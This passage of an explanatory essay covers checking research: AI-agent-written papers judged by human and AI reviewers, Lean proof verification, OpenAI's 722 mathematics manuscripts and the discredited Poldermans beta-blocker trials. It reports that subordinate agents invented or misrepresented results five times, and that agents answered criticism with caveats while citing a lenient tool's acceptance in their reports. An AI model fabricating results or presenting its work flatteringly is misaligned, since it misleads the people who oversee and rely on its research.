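The other paper examined whether researchers can control a language model's personality by adjusting its weights. Its agent chose five traits without a clear reason, trained models on text typical of each trait, and measured success largely by counting words typical of that trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, noted that this could exaggerate the degree of control because the training and the measurement relied on the same vocabulary.

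Neither author had to uncover faked results. They noticed most of the faults by comparing the conclusions with the experiments in the paper, which someone outside the project could also have done. Kirgis and colleagues had set up an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form, and it raised many of the same objections:

| Topic | Original author's objection | AI reviewer's comment |
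|---|---|---|
| Personality | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and give the easiest possible case |
| Personality | Counting typical words may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| TabPFN | A few failures do not show that nothing works | Six failed statistics do not establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The proposed method copies earlier work | The method is off-the-shelf and largely confirms what people already believed |

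The original authors' knowledge was more useful for judging which faults were fatal. The AI reviews listed the serious objections beside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The agents' own AI reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject", but a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Nguyen also knew from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, and could name the studies its method resembled. A reviewer from a different specialty with two hours to review the paper might have missed the resemblance.

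It is harder to say whether ordinary reviewers would have rejected the papers. Both were so badly written that any reader would have been suspicious, and both broke the conference's page limit, which was reason enough to reject them unread. A clearer paper with the same underlying faults might have done better. Kirgis and colleagues point to NeurIPS's own tests, in which two committees judging the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

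The team read the agents' logs and found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented a result. Each time, the lead agent had checked the work and caught the problem before the final draft. If it had not, a reviewer who saw only the paper would have had little chance of finding the error.

The experiment covered two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. A repeat of the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults. Some of the team had already publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether AI reviewers would accept a good one.

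### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians can check their work much more strictly with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can verify them. The user writes the theorem as a formal statement and must prove it from axioms, definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each one follows from a permitted rule. If a sign error takes the proof from x − 3 = 5 to x = 2, the kernel rejects that step and the proof fails, however convincing the rest looks.

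Because of this check, an AI system can fail almost all the time and still be useful. If the catch rate d is 1, the break-even formula becomes

p < (V − K) / (V + R).

If a proof is worth $1,000, each attempt costs $1 to generate and check, and discarding a failure costs nothing, the system breaks even at a failure rate of 99.9%.

Peer review cannot filter such a stream of attempts. If 1% of attempts are correct and reviewers accept 34% of the wrong ones, as in the example of three reviewers, about 97% of the accepted results will be wrong, even if reviewers accept every correct one. With a check that accepts only one wrong attempt in a million, about one accepted result in 10,000 will be wrong.

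Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot tell whether that statement says what the mathematician meant. The twin prime conjecture, which nobody had proved when Lean was created, holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. In formal terms, for every number N there is some p > N such that

p is prime **and** p + 2 is prime.

If someone writes "or" instead of "and", the statement only requires infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. Lean would correctly accept a proof of it, and a careless reader might think that a famous problem had been solved. Mistakes in definitions are harder to spot. For whole numbers from zero upward, for example, Lean by default evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, which can change the meaning of a formula that looks right. Lean also lets users add their own axioms or use the word "sorry"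 to leave a gap in a proof, but software can list these axioms and gaps.

More proof attempts do not remove the risk that a formal statement is wrong, and they can increase it if the AI also writes the statements. For example, an AI might write 1,000 formal statements, 50 of which do not match what its users meant. It might prove 1% of the accurate ones, or about ten. Mistakes often make a theorem easier to prove, so it might prove 20% of the inaccurate ones, which is another ten. About half of the verified results would then prove the wrong thing. A person still has to compare each statement with the original problem, though this usually takes much less work than checking the proof.

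### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Only some of the mathematical results OpenAI released in 2026 came with a Lean proof. In August it published ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each group has one main result, about 216 relied on written arguments alone.

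OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts.

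The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the true error rate could be much higher, because experts need far longer than a few days to read hundreds of papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Some of the writing is also too obscure to check easily. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the solution to one of his favourite problems.

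A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof that it said solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so the theorem probably stands. OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them, and a human referee still needs to check the written one.

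When OpenAI announced another major result on 26 October, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, it withheld the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Mathematicians can usually wait for such checks because a false theorem seldom injures anyone, though it may waste the time of people who build on it, as the sign error did when it spoiled two further manuscripts.

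### A discredited trial and the patients who followed

Errors in medical research can do much more harm than errors in mathematical proofs, and no program can check a clinical trial the way Lean checks a proof. A reviewer sees a summary of what happened to the patients and generally has to trust that it is accurate.

Don Poldermans, a Dutch researcher, led trials which suggested that beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, would protect patients during surgery on parts of the body other than the heart. A European guideline recommended the treatment. It relied heavily on his work, and he chaired the committee that wrote it, according to *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths* (Hawkes, 2013). The committee was therefore a poor check on his trials. According to *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (European Society of Cardiology, 2014), critics began to scrutinise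 his research at the end of 2011. Serious flaws discredited the trials.

Researchers at Imperial College London then combined the nine remaining trials they considered trustworthy, which had 10,529 patients in total (summarised in NHS's *Meta analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of blockade*). Patients who started beta blockers were 27% more likely to die. The guideline covered 2.5 million operations a year in the UK, and the team estimated that following it might have caused up to 10,000 deaths, according to Journal Watch (2013). Darrel Francis, one of the researchers, said there was no reliable way to assess the extent of the harm.

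Doctors were unlikely to notice the harm themselves. If 1.9% of patients die after surgery with the drug, a 27% increase means about 1.5% would have died without it. A surgeon who performs 200 such operations a year would see less than one extra death a year, which would look like any other death after surgery.

In January 2014, Francis and his colleague Graham Cole published a much larger estimate for Europe. They multiplied the number of operations by the death rate and by the share of deaths attributable to the drug:

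40,000,000 × 0.019 × (0.27 / 1.27) ≈ 160,000 deaths a year,

or 800,000 over five years. The *European Heart Journal* removed the article within 48 hours. Its editor explained that the article contained scientific claims and that a colleague had let it bypass peer review, as Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014) reported. Cole and Francis replied that they had only multiplied published numbers and that other estimates were possible.

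A reader objected on Retraction Watch that the 40 million operations included many minor ones and many patients at low risk. If only a fifth were major and half of those patients were at high risk, the estimate would fall tenfold, to about 16,000 deaths a year. The UK estimate had counted only operations for which the guideline recommended the drug. The 27% was also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1% to 60%, which gives a range of about 7,500 to 285,000 deaths a year even if all 40 million operations are counted. Both calculations assume that doctors followed the guideline, and some probably did not.

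The dispute over the size of the harm left open what doctors should do in the meantime. In August 2014, more than two and a half years after the scrutiny began, Cole and Francis (2014) wrote that the European guidelines had been slow to change and called for a way to amend them quickly. Even at the reader's lower figure, if doctors had kept following the advice, each year of delay would have caused about 16,000 more deaths.
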